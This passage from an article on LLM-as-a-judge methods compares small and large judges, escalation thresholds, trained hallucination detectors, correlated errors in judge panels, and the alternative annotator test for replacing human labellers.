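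Much of the gap to Opus comes from reasoning. Qwen3.5-4B, a general model from the same family as Kev, scored 65.6% on JudgeBench when it had to answer at once and 84.0% when it could first write up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning, about the same as GPT-5.6 without reasoning (84.4%). With reasoning, Qwen3.5-4B took about two minutes per verdict on a laptop, compared with 0.7 seconds for a Kev 4B request. GPT-5.6 rose to 93.1% with reasoning, so it kept an advantage, although Qwen3.5-4B often reached its token limit.

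A stronger model can also help a small judge by writing reference answers, without judging every response itself. When GPT-5.6 wrote a short reference answer to each JudgeBench question and Kev 4B only checked whether a response agreed with it, Kev's accuracy rose from 66.6% to 88.0%. This method suits evaluations that compare many models on the same questions. In a test with sixteen responses per question, one reference answer and sixteen Kev verdicts cost about half a cent, compared with eight cents for GPT-5.6 to judge all sixteen with reasoning. The top-ranked response was correct for 87.2% of questions with Kev and 91.2% with GPT-5.6, a difference that could be due to chance.

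The method needs questions with a single checkable answer. On RewardBench 2's tests of precise instruction-following, Kev scored 28% with a reference and 50% with a checklist.

### Passing uncertain items to a larger judge

If a small judge's mistakes are mostly among its least confident verdicts, a larger judge can take over only those verdicts. Subramanian tried this with Opus 5.5 as the larger judge. On 30% of the questions, he found the lowest confidence threshold that brought accuracy within one point of Opus's, then tested the same threshold on the rest.

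| First judge | Test | Alone | With escalation | Share escalated | Same share chosen at random | Opus alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kev 4B** | JudgeBench | 65.3% | 89.5% | 67% | 84.9% | 94.4% |
| **Kev 4B** | LLMBar | 78.2% | 91.0% | 80% | 88.9% | 91.7% |
| **Kev 4B** | RewardBench 2 | 68.5% | 73.4% | 16% | 71.9% | 90.5% |
| **Perplexity 27B** | JudgeBench | 81.5% | 91.5% | 41% | 86.7% | 94.4% |
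| **Perplexity 27B** | LLMBar | 90.0% | 91.7% | 17% | 90.3% | 91.7% |

Escalating items from Kev to Opus added 24 points to Kev's accuracy on JudgeBench, but nearly 20 of them came from having Opus judge two thirds of the items, regardless of which ones. Using Kev's confidence to choose the items added the other 4.6. Kev's AUROC for detecting its own mistakes was between 0.63 and 0.81 across five tests, compared with 0.71 to 0.90 for Perplexity's model. On LLMBar, Perplexity's model matched Opus at 21% of the cost. So a better first judge makes escalation cheaper, and the best setup may combine a medium-sized judge with a large one.

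The threshold can also fail on new questions. On RewardBench 2, the questions used to set it happened to be easier than the rest, so Kev escalated too rarely and finished 17 points behind Opus.

For a rare kind of error, an evaluator could send every flagged output to a larger judge, instead of every output with an uncertain verdict. At a true rate of 5%, the judge from the first example flags 13% of outputs. Suppose the larger judge clears 80% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the correct flags. Together, the two judges would have a specificity of 0.98 and a sensitivity of 0.71, and the measured rate would be 5.5%. The hallucinations that the small judge failed to flag would remain undetected.

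### Small detectors trained for the task

Training can make up for a large difference in size when the job is to compare a claim with a document. *MiniCheck* compared detectors on LLM-AggreFact in 2024:

| Detector | Parameters | Training examples | Balanced accuracy | Cost of the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4, prompted** | not published | – | 75.3% | $107 |
| **MiniCheck-FT5** | 770 million | 35,000 | 74.7% | $0.24 |
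| **The same base model, trained on ANLI** | 770 million | 163,000 | 61.4% | $0.24 |
| **T5-NLI-Mixed, an entailment model** | 11 billion | 1.7 million | 61.0% | $7.39 |

The two 770-million-parameter detectors differ by 13 points because of their training data. The researchers designed 14,000 of MiniCheck's examples to require combining information. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote a pair of sentences that support the fact only when taken together. It then wrote a document containing all the pairs. Leaving out one sentence usually produces a document that looks relevant but no longer supports the claim.

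GPT-4 is now an old model, and current judges may well beat MiniCheck. But on ExpertQA, one of the ten datasets in LLM-AggreFact, none of the 18 detectors, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, scored above 60%. Since such different detectors share this limit, it may come from the labels or the task.

Small detectors can also learn to find errors in reasoning. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to score every token of a mathematical solution. Four models of comparable or larger size marked the wrong passages in the training solutions. The table covers two of the four maths tests. It gives F1 scores for finding the wrong tokens in flawed solutions and, in the last two columns, the share of tokens flagged in correct solutions.

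| Detector | F1, MATH-500 | F1, AIME 2025 | False alarms, MATH-500 | False alarms, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3 0.6B, prompted** | 9.9 | 6.5 | 1.1% | 4.2% |
| **Qwen3 8B, prompted** | 49.5 | 48.9 | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| **Qwen3 0.6B, trained** | 63.6 | 64.3 | 5.2% | 10.7% |
| **Qwen3 8B, trained** | 64.6 | 68.9 | 1.3% | 4.2% |
| **QwQ-32B, critic** | 55.1 | 56.2 | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| **o4-mini, critic** | 71.4 | 76.1 | 0.1% | 0.0% |

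After training, the 0.6B model finds wrong tokens better than QwQ-32B, which has more than fifty times as many parameters and helped label its training data. OpenAI's o4-mini still has the highest F1 of the critics and trained detectors on all four tests, although the paper mentions its lead only on MATH-500. Among the trained detectors, greater size raised F1 by only 1 to 5 points but cut false alarms by more than half on every test. For an evaluator measuring a low error rate, that reduction could matter more than the F1 scores suggest. GPT-5 and o3 produced the reference labels, and people checked only a sample, so a detector that makes the same mistakes as those models would look better than it is.

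Trained detectors do worse on text unlike their training data. The 8B detector was trained on solutions by GPT-4o mini, and its F1 on MATH-500 fell from 64.6 to 41.4 when Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the solutions. An evaluator who used it to compare those two generators could miss more of Gemini's errors and rank Gemini too high. Adding code to the training data raised F1 on programming problems from 49.4 to 73.6.

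### Panels of judges and shared errors

Several judges from different families can outvote one judge's mistake, provided they don't all make it. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) examined how much this helps, using models that solve problems themselves rather than judge existing answers. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, choosing the answer that models from different families agreed on gave 56.7% accuracy, compared with 36.7% for choosing the most common answer among repeated samples from one model. The wrong answers were spread over many numbers, so they rarely formed a majority.

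A judge that replies only "hallucinated" or "not hallucinated" has just one way to be wrong, so mistaken judges always agree with each other. For such verdicts, Liu's formula for the chance that all $M$ judges are wrong reduces to

$$\prod_{j=0}^{M-1}\frac{ek+j}{k+j}, \qquad k=\frac{1}{\rho}-1$$

where $e$ is their average error rate and $\rho$ the correlation between their errors. Take three judges that are each wrong on 20% of items. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.8% of items and the majority on 10.4%. With a correlation of 0.5, those figures rise to 8.8% and 18.4%, so the vote barely improves on a single judge. The problem already appears in multiple-choice questions: on MMLU-Pro, all the models in the panel chose the same wrong option 14.3% of the time.

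This fits the AuthenHallu results, where three majority votes all did worse than the best single judge. Weak judges can also lower a panel's score. When Min and colleagues averaged the labels of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, the F1 for wrong tokens was 70.0, and adding two weaker critics lowered it to 60.2. Both combinations scored above 78 when the weights were learned from examples labelled by GPT-5 and o3, so learning how much to trust each judge helped more than adding judges.

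A panel can also reduce false alarms if an output counts as hallucinated only when two judges both flag it. For example, if the true rate is 5% and the panel is two copies of the first example's judge with independent errors, the reported rate would drop from 13.3% to 3.8%. With a correlation of 0.5 between their verdicts, both among hallucinated outputs and among the rest, it would drop only to 8.5%.

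### Testing whether a judge can replace annotators

With any of these options, the evaluator still has to determine whether the judge is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the judge with individual human annotators. The same test applies to a 770-million-parameter detector and to the largest available model.

At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The evaluator sets one annotator aside and checks, for each item, whether the judge or that annotator agrees more with the others. Suppose Ana and Ben mark an answer as hallucinated, Carla marks it as correct, and the judge marks it as hallucinated. With Carla set aside, the judge agrees with both Ana and Ben, while Carla agrees with neither, so the judge wins the item. With Ana set aside, she and the judge each agree with Ben but not Carla, so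 they tie, which counts as a win for both.

Let $\rho^f$ be the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the annotator, and $\rho^h$ the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the judge. A statistical test then asks whether

$$\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the judge being cheaper. With 100 items and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a judge with $\rho^f = 0.92$ against $\rho^h = 0.90$ clearly passes ($p$ of about 0.003). One with 0.88 against 0.92 does not ($p$ of about 0.09), even though its deficit is smaller than the allowance, because 100 items leave too much uncertainty. The evaluator repeats this for every annotator, corrects for making several comparisons, and accepts the judge if it beats at least half of them.

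Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some prompt. Commercial models did better than open ones. Adding worked examples to the prompt generally helped, but combining several verdicts did not have a similar benefit. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends the method to datasets in which different people label different items. It replaces one human label per item with the judge's and checks whether agreement within the group falls. Models passed in about half the cases, and the result depended mainly on the task.

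The test measures a judge against the annotators, so a judge can pass easily where the annotators often disagree with each other. When hallucinations are rare, even a judge that never flags anything could agree with the annotators often enough to pass. At a true rate of 5%, for example, only about five of 100 outputs are hallucinated. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version of the test for such unbalanced labels.

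Passing also doesn't make a count of flags accurate. A human annotator with a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.90 would report the same 13.3% as the judge in the first example. An evaluator who needs the true rate therefore still has to estimate both error rates and correct for them.
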